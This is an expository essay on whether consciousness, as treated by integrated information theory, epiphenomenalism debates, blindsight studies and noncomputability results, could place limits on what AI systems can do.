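Wiring can greatly change a system's total Φ. In one example, six units form a ring in which each unit copies the one before it. The ring is a complex, but its Φ is only 7.65 ibits, the theory's unit for Φ. Another six-unit network has many overlapping connections of different strengths. It contains more than 1.5 million overlaps, and its Φ is 11,452 ibits.

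In a feed-forward circuit, signals travel only one way. If unit A affects unit B but B never affects A, cutting every connection from B to A changes nothing, because there are none. Every feed-forward circuit, however large, has a cut like this. The least damaging cut therefore has no effect, so φs is zero and the circuit as a whole is not a complex.

A feed-forward circuit can still produce the same outputs as a recurrent one, in which signals loop back. For example, a circuit might receive a 0 or a 1 every second and have to report whether it has received an odd number of 1s so far. A recurrent circuit can do this by feeding its latest answer back and combining it with the next input. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, it reports "odd", "odd" and "even".

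We can remove the loop by building a separate stage for each input. The first stage receives the 1 and passes "odd" to the second. The second combines this with the 0 and passes "odd" to the third, which combines it with the last 1 and outputs "even". The answers are the same, but no signal returns to an earlier stage. This version needs a thousand stages for a thousand inputs.

The three counting systems from the IIT literature show the same thing at equal size. Each signals on every eighth input and goes through the same cycle of eight overall states. Albantakis and colleagues calculate a Φ of 21.01 for one and 3.64 for another, although both have a φs of 2. The third has a φs of zero and splits into three separate units. The researchers infer that a digital computer running an artificial general intelligence could in principle do everything conscious people do while experiencing nothing,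 or almost nothing.

How much weight this deserves depends on the evidence for IIT. The theory offers an explanation for why the cerebellum contributes little or nothing to experience despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum consists of many modules with few connections between them. IIT also inspired a clinical test that distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients well. Doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of the electrical response. But other theories also predict that consciousness needs brain activity that is both varied and connected. No one has calculated Φ for a brain, because the number of subsets and cuts grows so fast that a full calculation is feasible only for a few units.

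### A computer that simulates a small conscious system

Unlike the feed-forward circuits above, real computers store results and reuse them. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) therefore applies IIT to a simple stored-program computer. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues) gives the details. The system to be simulated had four units and the computer had 117, each either on or off.

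The computer holds the state of the four simulated units in its data registers and the rules for changing that state in its program. A selecting circuit uses the rules and the current state to find the next state. A clock then lets the registers change. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the original, but it goes through the same sequence of states for as long as both run.

According to IIT, the four original units form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The 117-unit computer has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Marshall and colleagues also treated sets of units as single components and still did not find the original's causal structure.

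They then had the computer simulate a different system of four units. These units followed Rule 110, a simple updating rule that can carry out any computation in a long enough row of units. The new system's causal structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer's own causal structure hardly changed, because it reflected how the computer was built, whatever program it ran.

Marshall and colleagues expect the same result for computers of any size, because one can add memory and programs without removing the bottlenecks through which all signals must pass. They are extrapolating from 117 units, and their argument depends on IIT being correct. Kanai and Ma could also accept that this computer isn't conscious, since it matches the original's sequence of states but not its internal causes. Even if IIT is wrong, the example shows that the same behaviour can come from very different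 causal structures.

The conclusion also covers only conventional computers, in which a central processor runs a stored program. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of the nervous system, could be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) goes further and accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense we are. Such a brain could be computable hardware, so IIT does not rule out conscious machines of that kind, let alone intelligent ones.

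### Two senses of "can't be computed"

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT, subtitled his 2019 book *The Feeling of Life Itself* with the claim that consciousness "can't be computed". He means that computing does not produce consciousness, which is not a claim about what Turing machines can compute. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test…*, Koch asked whether machines that passed a demanding conversational test would also feel anything. The question makes sense only if passing and feeling are different things. He also co-wrote the Findlay paper, which concludes that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour without having our experience.

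Φ itself is computable. For a finite network of on–off units with known rules, one could check every subset and every cut and calculate Φ to any desired precision, although this would take far too long for a large network.

By contrast, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *Is Consciousness Computable?*, use "computable" in Turing's sense. They argue that if a mind lost information each time it combined a new experience with its memories, it would keep damaging those memories. They therefore propose that consciousness integrates information without loss, and they prove that complete integration of this kind requires noncomputable functions. They conclude that if consciousness is unified in this way, no computer can model it.

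Suppose a program combines some memories into a single record that no other set of memories would produce. Another program could recover the originals by trying every possible set of memories until one produced that record. So whatever one program combines without loss, another can in principle separate. If true unity means that nothing could ever separate the parts, no program can create it.

The proof concerns perfectly integrated memory, which humans don't obviously have. People forget and misremember, so some loss seems normal. A program might also combine memories in a way that nobody could undo in practice, because searching through the possible memories could take longer than the age of the universe. Even if Maguire and colleagues are right about consciousness, they have not shown that a person with perfectly integrated memories could do anything that a computer with nearly perfect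 integration could not. They would need to show this for their result to support viewpoint C.

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues used feed-forward copies against IIT itself in 2019. Replacing a recurrent network with a feed-forward one is called "unfolding" it, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people report or do.
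2. For any recurrent network, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. A brain and its unfolded copy would therefore give the same reports in every experiment, but IIT implies that only the brain is conscious.
4. No experiment of this kind could show that the recurrent wiring matters. IIT is either false or untestable.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) points out that the argument applies to every theory that ties consciousness to a causal structure regardless of its outward effects. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel extended it in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). Testing a theory means comparing the experience it predicts with the experience researchers infer from reports. If changing the mechanism can change the prediction but leave the reports the same, some system will always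 contradict the theory. If prediction and report can never differ, no result could count against the theory.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, replies that the argument leaves out first-person experience. A healthy adult who reports seeing red can compare the report with the experience. The unfolded copy has no experience to compare it with, so its reports aren't the same kind of evidence. On this view, we should test IIT on people and then apply it to other systems. Each of us can make this comparison in our own case, but a scientist can't make it for someone else's report, and an unfolded copy would also claim to have made it.

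Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, showed that a feed-forward copy need not be larger than the original. So another possible reply, that an unfolded brain would be impossibly large, does not help with small systems. In their examples, the copy and the original differ only in which patterns of 0s and 1s represent which states. They object that such an arbitrary choice should not decide whether something is conscious.

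Both sides accept that the unfolded copy would behave the same, so neither gives a reason to think that an unconscious machine must be less intelligent. Both also assume that the brain can be unfolded, meaning that it is a network that moves between distinct states according to rules. Someone who holds viewpoint C would reject that assumption.

### Replacing neurons with a computer

IIT leads to Chalmers's conclusion about one version of the neuron replacement. If each chip has the same connections and the same effects as the neuron it replaces, the causal structure stays the same, and so does the experience.

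Suppose that the surgeons connect the man's remaining neurons to a conventional computer, which simulates all the neurons they have removed. The computer sends the right signals back, so he behaves as before. IIT implies that as the computer replaces more of his brain, the conscious part of him must eventually shrink or break up. When the last neuron is gone, there is almost no experience left, but he still says that the tomato is bright red.

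Murray Shanahan used variations on this thought experiment in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) to criticise the claim that a perfectly simulated brain would be unconscious. He did not want to reject IIT altogether or defend functionalism. He thought we should wait until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious.

Supporters of IIT accept the strange result. *What we are is more than what we do* argues that what a system does can differ from what it is, so behaviour alone, including the man's words, cannot settle whether he is conscious. This reply is a problem because we normally rely on people's words to test theories of consciousness, including IIT. It also means that performance can't show when his experience disappeared, since he would pass every test before, during and after the operation.

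### Consciousness without intelligence

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that IIT attributes consciousness to things that do nothing intelligent. He considered expander graphs, which are networks with relatively few links, but with many links between the two parts however one divides them into sizeable parts. Aaronson argued that a network of very simple logic gates connected in this way would have a large Φ, and that adding more gates could raise it above the Φ of a human brain, even if the network only checked a string of 0s and 1s for errors. He thought it obvious that such a network would not be more conscious than a person, and concluded that Φ does not measure consciousness.

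Tononi replied that the network would be conscious, and that even a plain two-dimensional grid of logic gates could be. He told Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Someone who does this experiences extended space, although they aren't solving a problem and nothing in front of them changes. Tononi thinks grid-like networks in the cortex are responsible for that experience. Albantakis adds that every complete theory of consciousness must imply that some very simple system is conscious. She argues that it is unscientific to require a minimum size or complexity just to avoid this implication.

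The reply is consistent, but the blank wall example only shows that a person can have an experience while doing very little. It doesn't show that a grid can have one on its own. Aaronson also used an earlier definition of Φ, so his exact figures don't apply to the current version of the theory, though six well-connected units can still reach a Φ of 11,452.

If IIT is correct, a system can have either consciousness or intelligence without the other. Its supporters still need to explain why the two seem to go together in animals. Albantakis describes computer experiments in which researchers evolved simple simulated creatures with small neural networks. Over many generations, integrated information increased if the environment was complex enough and the networks were under constraints like those on living things. This is likely because a loop lets a few units do work that would otherwise take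 a long chain of them, and brains have limited space and energy. Engineers with enough space and power for the longer chain can do without the loop.

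## Do qualia affect what people say and do?

The causal premise is that qualia affect behaviour. Most people would accept this without argument. A sharp pain seems to make us wince, and the memory of an embarrassing moment seems to make us blush. But epiphenomenalists, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* explains, think we wince because of the brain process that causes the pain, not because of the pain itself. The biologist Thomas Huxley, who held this view, compared mental events in 1874 to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work.

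If Huxley was right, the causal premise is false, and the inference from noncomputable qualia to a limit on machine intelligence stops here.

### The causal closure of physics

The main reason for epiphenomenalism is the causal closure of physics, the principle that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. A hand moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerve impulses reach them, and the impulses come from other neurons or from sense organs. According to the physical account of motion, the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, changes shape only when a physical force acts on it. If a non-physical mind could slightly change the gland's shape, as René Descartes thought, that account would be false.

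Closure rules out physical effects of qualia only if qualia are not physical. Many philosophers think that a pain is an event in the brain, in which case it can make a hand move, like other brain events. On that view the causal premise is true, but the no-match premise gets no support, because the brain event might be easy to compute. Closure also leaves open whether physics is computable. On Penrose's viewpoint C, for example, the brain activity that produces awareness is physical, but no computer can simulate it.

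Interactionists keep the causal premise by rejecting closure. They hold that experiences are not physical but still affect neurons. They would then have to show that no program could calculate those effects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) reports that the most persuasive objection to the view may be that it is plainly absurd. Epiphenomenalists reply that we can't simply see what causes what. Storms regularly follow a falling barometer, but a drop in air pressure causes both. One brain event could likewise cause both a pain and the movement that follows it. Someone who touches a hot stove may even pull back before feeling any pain. This shows that pulling back doesn't require pain, but pain could still sometimes cause it.

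Another objection to epiphenomenalism is that natural selection can favour a trait only if it affects what an organism does, so consciousness must have effects if it was selected for. Epiphenomenalists answer that selection favoured certain brain processes, and that experience came with them. The psychologist William James raised a version that is harder to answer. If pleasure and pain do nothing, an animal whose brain made it avoid fire would survive just as well if burns felt delightful, so epiphenomenalists need some other explanation of why harmful things mostly feel bad and useful things mostly feel good.

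Epiphenomenalists reply that "pleasure" refers to whatever feeling accompanies activity in the brain's reward system, which makes animals repeat what they have just done. Natural selection ties that system to useful activities, so pleasure accompanies them too. This explains which feeling we call "pleasure", but it seems to leave James's question open, because it doesn't explain why activity in the reward system feels good.

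### Why people talk about their qualia

The most serious objection is that if qualia have no effects, they don't cause what people say about them. A man's pain wouldn't cause him to say "I am in terrible pain", and it seems that he would say it even if he felt nothing. Likewise, an epiphenomenalist's qualia would contribute nothing to a book she wrote about them.

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, calls a closely related problem the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He imagines a zombie twin, a creature physically identical to him that has no experience at all. The twin spends his days writing chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness, and he professes a particular love for deep greens and purples. Some physical explanation accounts for everything the twin writes. Since the same processes occur in Chalmers's brain, the same explanation accounts for Chalmers's book. The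 paradox comes from four claims:

1. Physics is causally closed.
2. The physical facts settle what people judge and say about consciousness, so a physical duplicate of a person would make the same judgments.
3. The physical facts do not settle in this way whether anyone is conscious, since we can conceive of a zombie without contradiction.
4. We know that we are conscious.

Given the first two claims, we can in principle explain people's judgments about consciousness in physical terms. Given the third, we can do so without mentioning consciousness. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth. We know that there are stars partly because stars affect us, and a belief in stars that had nothing to do with stars would not be knowledge.

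Chalmers finds the problem more troubling for some judgments than for others. "That's red!" is about an object, and the eye and brain can explain it. "I'm having a red sensation now" and "Sensations are mysterious" are about experience itself, so it is much stranger if experience plays no part in explaining them. He calls consciousness *explanatorily* irrelevant but leaves open whether it is causally irrelevant.

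In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) raises the worry that if consciousness only accompanies the processes that make us say we are conscious, it seems at best a coincidence that we are right.

The physicist Avshalom Elitzur avoids the coincidence by denying the first claim. He argues that since people talk about consciousness, the laws of physics must be incomplete, and consciousness must help direct physical events. Illusionists deny the fourth claim. They think the brain represents itself as having special inner qualities that it doesn't have, and that phenomenal consciousness, strictly speaking, doesn't exist. If they are right, people have no qualia that a computer could lack.

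Epiphenomenalists accept all four claims and argue that the coincidence is only apparent. Even if the man's pain did cause his words, it would do so through a series of neural events, and no one could tell from the last event how the series began. On this account, his words are informative because he wouldn't have said them unless he had been in pain. That can be true if a single brain event causes both the pain and the words.

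The reply works only if a reliable law connects brain events of that kind with pain. The philosopher Michael Pauen points out that epiphenomenalists can't produce evidence for such a law. They might remember a hundred occasions when the brain event and the pain occurred together, but their brains would have stored the same memories if the pains had never happened.

Chalmers instead answers that we know our experiences by being directly acquainted with them. He thinks the experience is part of the belief about it and helps to justify that belief, whether or not it causes anything. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* also appeals to acquaintance. Chalmers had earlier rejected accounts based only on a reliable link between experience and belief. He argued that such a link can't explain why we are certain that we are conscious, because we can't be certain that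 the link holds. The philosopher Tim Bayne objects that acquaintance can't explain this certainty either, for the same reason.

Chalmers is somewhat drawn to another possibility, that experience carries out the processes that cognitive scientists describe from outside. A functional description of the brain might specify that one state leads to another and then to the words "I am in pain", but not what those states are in themselves. If one of them is the pain, the pain causes the words. Chalmers admits it is not easy to see how experience could play exactly the required role, and he worries that the structure of the processes might explain the words without experience.

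This last answer would save the causal premise by giving experience a role in a process that we can also describe functionally, so a program might go through the same steps. Chalmers himself describes how a machine could talk about consciousness using only ordinary computation. A robot might be able to report what it perceives but have no access to the workings of its sensors. If someone asks how it knows that a tricycle is red, it can't list the sensors that responded, so it says that the tricycle just looks red. If it can also reflect on its own states, it may start to ask why red looks the way it does.

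That was speculation, but Chalmers later discussed a working program by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris that reproduces some features of human reports about experience. He says the program is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious. It doesn't show that a program could match everything people say about their experiences. Still, although the man who says he is in pain gives us a reason to believe that pain has effects, this doesn't suggest that a program couldn't produce the same effects.

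### A proof about consciousness on chips

In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) draw a conclusion about computers from the assumption that consciousness has effects, which they call "dynamical relevance". Consciousness is dynamically relevant if a conscious system changes over time differently from what a theory that leaves consciousness out would predict. For example, suppose a theory predicts a car's path from its steering, accelerator and brakes. A heavy box in the boot changes the path, so the load is dynamically relevant, but the colour of the seats is not.

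Kleiner and Ludwig then turn to how companies make computer chips. Before manufacture, engineers use simulations and formal checks to make sure that the design will carry out the specified computation. Electrons can leak through the thinnest layers of a transistor, for example, and the design must keep this from altering results. After manufacture, engineers test the chip itself. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

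1. Suppose that consciousness is dynamically relevant and that an AI system running on such chips is conscious.
2. The system's physical states must then follow a different course from the one that physics without consciousness predicts. The difference may be tiny, affecting a few electrons and none of the chip's 0s and 1s.
3. Because engineers have checked the chips, the actual course and the predicted course both carry out the specified computation.
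4. Whether an AI system is conscious depends on its computation and not on physical details below that level. Since the system is conscious on the actual course, it would also be conscious on the predicted one.
5. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious system ever follows the predicted course. This is a contradiction, so the system is not conscious.

The proof needs the fourth step to rule out effects of consciousness that don't change a chip's output. If experience made a chip add 17 and 25 and get 43, the tests would detect the error. But they wouldn't detect an effect that moved a few electrons and left the answer at 42. Someone who ties consciousness to a machine's physical causal structure, as integrated information theory does, would reject the fourth step.

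Chip testing is also imperfect. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that the faults it misses are mostly random, whereas they expect consciousness to have systematic effects. They add that in chips built to compute with probabilities, consciousness could influence which outcome occurs on a given run, though not how often each outcome occurs overall. Quantum computers might allow it more influence if consciousness has something to do with measurement.

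Kleiner and Ludwig find dynamical relevance plausible, though they do not claim to have established it. Their reason is that experiments on consciousness seem to rely on it. If a woman presses a button to show that she has seen a flash, researchers can learn about her experience from the press only if the experience influenced what she did.

However, dynamical relevance is a stronger claim than the causal premise. Kleiner and Ludwig prove that if consciousness is relevant at one level of description, it is relevant at every lower level. So if experience alters what a neuroscientist's theory would predict for a brain, it also alters what quantum physics would predict. The theorem doesn't apply if pain is a brain process that obeys ordinary physics. Someone who holds that view can say that pain makes the woman press the button, and still deny that her brain behaves any differently from what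 physicists would expect.

Even if we grant the assumption, the theorem concerns what machines feel, not what they can do. Suppose that the experience of pain doubles the strength of a certain signal in the brain, and that no theory without consciousness predicts the doubling. Experience is then dynamically relevant. But a programmer who learned of the effect could write an instruction that doubles the signal on a chip. The chip would carry it out because it is designed to follow its instructions, even though experience can't affect what the chip does.

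The machine would fall short only if experience contributed something that no program could calculate, and the proof doesn't imply that. Kleiner and Ludwig also argue, as a corollary, that if an AI system says it is conscious, it can't be saying so because it is conscious. By the same reasoning, the system could still say it.

### Feeling something and being able to use it

Researchers can also study what experience does by comparing how people use information they are aware of with how they use information they are not aware of. But "aware" has two meanings, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. A state is phenomenally conscious if it feels like something to be in it. It is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the deliberate control of action.

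When a woman smells burning toast, her experience has a particular quality, which is phenomenal consciousness. She can also mention the smell, work out what is burning and decide to switch off the toaster, which is access. In people, the two usually occur together. Access is defined by what a system can do with information, so a computer could have it. For example, if a kitchen robot's smoke sensor sent data to its planning and speech programs, the information would be available to the robot in much the same way, whether or not it smelled anything.

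When people lose awareness of something and can no longer act on it, they have lost access to it as well as the feeling of it. The loss of access may explain the whole deficit, so Block warned against concluding from such cases that the feeling had enabled them to act.

### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain where most signals from the eyes arrive, leaves people blind in part or all of their visual field. When researchers make them guess, some can still respond to things they say they can't see. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* lists patients who could point to a stimulus in the blind area, tell shapes apart or distinguish facial expressions. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues called this ability blindsight.

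Weiskrantz had earlier removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey named Helen. A year later she seemed completely blind, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey recounts in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025). Humphrey, then a student, noticed that an older pathway from her eyes to the midbrain was still intact. Frogs see with such a pathway, so he sat with her and offered her treats for trying to use her eyes. By the end of a week she would reach for a flashing light, and after seven years she could run around a cluttered arena and pick peanuts off the floor.

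Unlike Helen, a man known as TN could report what he saw. At 52, he had two strokes 36 days apart, which destroyed the visual cortex on one side of his brain and then on the other. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a test of his sight in which small white circles, some flickering and some still, appeared at 64 positions on a screen, and he reported none of them.

In 2008, researchers asked a blind man known as TN to walk down a long corridor with obstacles in it. According to an account from Hanover College, they told him that the corridor was empty and that he wouldn't need his cane. He agreed reluctantly, and a researcher followed in case he stumbled. He stepped around a box and avoided a tripod. De Gelder and colleagues (2008), in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, reported that he walked the whole corridor, although brain scans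 showed no working visual cortex. They concluded that other pathways can guide a person around obstacles without perceptual awareness, but they couldn't tell which pathway TN was using.

TN is a single patient, and his strokes spared some tissue near the visual cortex. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* explains that Weiskrantz came to distinguish two types of blindsight because some patients are faintly aware of something moving in the blind area. Extensive testing found no sign of this awareness in TN, but the tests relied largely on what he could report, so they are better evidence about access than about feeling.

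Outside the corridor, TN lived as a blind man. *Neural correlates of body and face perception* reports that he used a stick to find obstacles and needed another person to guide him when he walked. His brain could steer him past a tripod, but he apparently could not decide to rely on this. He lacked what Block calls access, the ability to put visual information to deliberate use. The case therefore doesn't show whether a feeling of seeing would have added anything to access.

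### Arithmetic without awareness

Reading and arithmetic seem closer to thinking than walking round a box does, and Asael Sklar and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and Doing Arithmetic Nonconsciously*, reported that people can read phrases and solve sums without being aware of them. They used continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees rapidly changing patterns while the other sees a still image. The patterns can keep the image out of awareness for much longer than the split second that older methods allowed. The images showed short phrases or sums with single-digit numbers, such as 9 − 3 − 4. Over nine experiments, Sklar and colleagues measured how quickly the images reached awareness or whether they affected later responses. If people responded faster to a 2 than to some other number after the hidden sum, that would be a sign of unconscious arithmetic.

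*Definitely maybe* (2015) discusses these experiments as a test of the principle that unconscious processes can perform the same functions as conscious ones. Ran Hassin, the study's senior researcher, proposed this principle.

The psychologist David Shanks objected to how the researchers decided who was unaware. In *Regressive research* (2017) he noted that only three of the nine experiments included an objective test of awareness, and he examined one of them in detail. The problem arises when researchers run such a test and then keep only the people who scored no better than chance. A participant who sees just enough to be right 55 per cent of the time may score 50 per cent through bad luck and be kept. A group that looks unaware may therefore, on average, have seen something.

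Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original data in 2018 and found generally weak evidence that the hidden sums affected responses. The data also did not support the original claim that the effect occurred for subtraction but not for addition.

Evidence for simpler unconscious effects is better. In *Unconscious response priming during continuous flash suppression* (2018), Koivisto and Grassini hid an arrow pointing left or right before showing a visible one. When people reported no awareness of the hidden arrow, they guessed its direction no better than chance, but it still affected their responses to the visible arrow. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) reports a slightly more complex effect, in which people seemed to register whether two hidden digits fell on the same side of 5.

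Results from flash suppression still vary widely. Some researchers suggest that people process the meaning of a hidden image more easily when they attend elsewhere. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023) tested this with hidden numbers in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing* and found that directing attention made no difference.

Awareness seems to matter more when a task has several steps. In *The Cognitive Architecture for Chaining of Two Mental Operations*, Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene (2009) asked people to add 2 to a digit, or subtract 2 from it, and then decide whether the result was larger than 5. When the digit appeared too briefly for people to see it consciously, they could still do either step alone better than chance, but they could not use the result of one step in the other. This suggests that, in people, keeping an intermediate result and reusing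 it is associated with awareness.

When researchers hide a digit, they change what happens in the brain as well as what the person experiences, and an epiphenomenalist will say that the change in the brain explains the failure. To show that the experience itself affects what people do, an experiment would have to remove it and leave everything else in the brain as it was, and nobody knows how to do that.

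A result of this kind also could not support the no-match premise. Adding 2 to a digit and comparing the answer with 5 takes a line or two of computer code. People may well need awareness to do it, but a pocket calculator can do the sum and pass the result to the next step.

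## Could a noncomputable process do anything a computer could not match?

Suppose that qualia affect behaviour and that the brain process behind them is noncomputable. Anyone who argues from this that AI is limited must still defend the no-match premise, that no program can reproduce the effect on behaviour even approximately. Taken literally, that premise is false for any creature with a limited lifespan, for a reason that doesn't depend on how brains work.

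### Lookup tables

Every function with finitely many inputs is computable, because a program can list each input next to its output. This includes any finite piece of a noncomputable function. No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. But for any thousand programs there is a list of a thousand correct answers, and a program containing that list would be right about all of them. We might not know which list is correct, but computability only requires that the right program exists.

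In principle we could put a woman's whole life into such a table. If her senses can distinguish only finitely many signals in each tenth of a second, and her life has finite length, she could have only finitely many histories. Each row would contain one possible history up to some moment and what she would do next. A computer that recorded its inputs and looked up the matching row would behave as she would in every situation she could meet. This argument holds whatever kind of physics her brain uses.

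The table would be too large to build. For just 1,000 inputs that are each 0 or 1, it would need 2^1000 rows, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a black-and-white picture 32 dots wide and 32 dots high has more than 1,000 dots. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson considers a table of one person's responses in every possible interaction of up to five minutes, which would not fit in the observable universe either.

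### Short programs and fast programs

A defender of the no-match premise can therefore set lookup tables aside and ask for a program small enough to store and fast enough to use. Most tables have no such program. For example, almost every table that assigns a yes or a no to each string of 1,000 binary digits has no program shorter than a trillion digits, because there are 2^(2^1000) such tables but fewer than 2^(10¹²) programs that short.

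But the tables for ordinary skills are very unusual. Adding two 500-digit binary numbers also takes 1,000 binary inputs, so its table has 2^1000 rows, yet the method children learn at school adds them in about 500 steps. Human behaviour must have a compact source too, since a brain fits inside a skull. The dispute is over whether a program of manageable size can do what the brain does. No such program could match a small device that correctly answered one halting question after another. Someone could coherently claim that the brain contains something like that device, but the claim needs evidence.

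Calling a task noncomputable is different from saying it is too slow to compute. *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* (Bringsjord, 2009) points out that the functions people call intractable are all computable. If a computer can't match a creature with a limited lifespan, it is because every adequate program is too big or too slow, which could happen even if the creature's brain were computable. Aaronson sees no evidence that brains can efficiently solve even computable NP-hard problems, for which nobody has found a fast general method, let alone noncomputable problems.

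### Ability beyond a lifetime

One might object that what someone can do in a lifetime is the wrong measure of ability. We say that a girl who has learned addition can add any two whole numbers, even though some are too long for her to read before she dies. A table of the sums she could finish would leave out the rule she learned. Perhaps the human mind likewise has an ability that, given unlimited time and paper, would let it do something no program could.

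The logician Kurt Gödel thought Turing had overlooked this possibility. Gödel read Turing as assuming that a finite mind can have only finitely many distinguishable states. He replied that the number might be finite at each stage of the mind's development and still "converge to infinity" as it developed (quoted in Joachim Hertel, *Hypercomputing Minds*, 2020).

Growth of this kind isn't enough. A Turing machine also has more possible configurations as it fills more of its tape, while its table of instructions stays the same size. For Gödel's argument to work, the mind would have to develop in a way that no fixed program could reproduce.

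With the girl, we know what to idealise. She adds column by column and carries, so we imagine her doing the same thing with more paper and no slips. Nobody has described a method by which a mind could go on settling halting questions for ever. Nor can we infer one from people's successes so far, because any finite record of answers fits infinitely many functions, some computable and some not. (The best-known attempts to derive an unlimited ability start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem instead.)

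General intelligence only requires doing about as well as a capable person over a human lifetime. A machine that kept up with such a person for eighty years would meet that standard, even if it would have fallen behind after ten billion years.

### What a random coin adds

Some noncomputable processes are no help with anything. An endless series of fair coin tosses is noncomputable with probability one, as is the endless record of a radioactive sample's decays. Any given program has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of matching the first *n* tosses, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so its chance of matching the whole series is zero. All programs fit in one numbered list, so the chance that any of them matches is at most the sum of those zeros, which is also zero.

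In 1956 de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, asked whether a machine that could toss such a coin would compute any functions that ordinary machines can't. They proved that it would not. Roughly, suppose that for every input the machine gives the right answer with a probability of more than one half. An ordinary computer can find that answer without a coin:

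1. It works out what the machine would do after each possible series of tosses, starting with the shortest.
2. It adds up the probability of each answer. If the machine answers "yes" after two heads, after heads then tails and after tails then heads, for example, "yes" has a probability of at least three quarters.
3. It stops as soon as one answer's total passes one half. That answer must be right, because all the wrong answers together have a probability of less than one half.

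This may take far longer than tossing the coin would, but the theorem is about what machines can compute at all.

De Leeuw and colleagues showed that a biased coin does let a machine compute new functions if the probability of heads is a noncomputable number, because a long run of tosses gradually reveals the digits of that probability. If the *k*th binary digit is 1 exactly when program number *k* halts, the machine could use the digits to tell which programs halt. But each further digit takes about four times as many tosses, so at a billion tosses a second, learning the fiftieth would take more than ten trillion years. The coin would therefore be of almost no use to a creature that lived for eighty years.

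Randomness is useful in games such as rock, paper, scissors, where nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but a player who follows a simple fixed pattern soon loses. However, the player only needs choices that the opponent can't predict, and a program can calculate a sequence that no human opponent could tell from a random one.

### A wave with a noncomputable height

A more interesting example comes from physics. In 1981, Pour-El and Richards studied the wave equation, which describes waves such as sound in air. They showed that, under this equation, a wave can start in a shape that a program can calculate to any precision and develop into one that no program can calculate.

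To see how this can happen, imagine a wave that starts at rest and has the same height at every point the same distance *r* from a centre. Let f(*r*) be that starting height, and choose units in which waves travel a distance of 1 in a time of 1. The equation then gives the height at the centre at time *t*:

f(*t*) + *t* × f′(*t*)

At time 1, the height at the centre is f(1) + f′(1), where f′ is the slope of the starting shape. Ripples from every direction arrive there together, and the height they produce depends on both the height and the steepness of the starting shape.

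Some curves have a height that a program can calculate to any precision but a slope that no program can calculate. We can build such a curve by numbering all the programs and running them side by side. If program *k* halts after *n* steps, we add 2⁻ᵏ to the curve's slope, but only within 2⁻ⁿ of the point *r* = 1, with the edges smoothed. A program that halts late changes the slope over such a short distance that the curve's height hardly changes. We can therefore calculate the height to any precision after running the programs for a limited time. But the slope at *r* = 1 includes the full 2⁻ᵏ for every program that ever halts, so its binary digits show which programs halt, and no program can calculate that.

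Real waves can't carry this much detail. If the distance of 1 is a metre, a program that halts after 40 steps requires a feature about 10⁻¹² metres across. That is roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom, too small for a wave in air, which is made of molecules. Reading off fifty of the answers would also require measuring the height at the centre to about one part in 10¹⁵. Pour-El and Richards also found that their result depends on how we compare waves. If we count two waves as close when the difference between them carries little energy, computable starting data always lead to a computable wave.

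Precision is also the problem with a proposal about neural networks. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed that idealised networks can compute more than any Turing machine if their connection strengths are numbers with endless digits. A single strength could then encode the whole halting function. Lokhorst (2000) collected objections to the idea that the brain is such a machine, starting with the Bekenstein bound, a limit from physics on how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain. If the bound holds, no connection in a brain can store infinitely many digits. *Supermachines and Superminds* treats people and all other known organisms as probably finite state machines, which are in effect digital computers with limited memory.

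Brains are also noisy. If random jostling disturbs the tenth digit of a signal, the brain can't make reliable use of the fiftieth, and a program that rounds the signal will work just as well. A chaotic process could amplify a difference in the fiftieth digit until it changed what someone did, but it would amplify the noise too, so the result would be more like a coin toss than the answer to a halting question.

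This point applies to physical systems. Noise doesn't remove noncomputability from every mathematical model. *Noisy Turing Machines* reports an argument that a little noise makes certain undecidable questions "practically" decidable, and a proof that some questions about slightly disturbed Turing machines remain undecidable. Penrose (1990) thought that physical law could allow an action no computer can simulate, but probably only where present physics has an important gap. He doesn't rely on ordinary waves.

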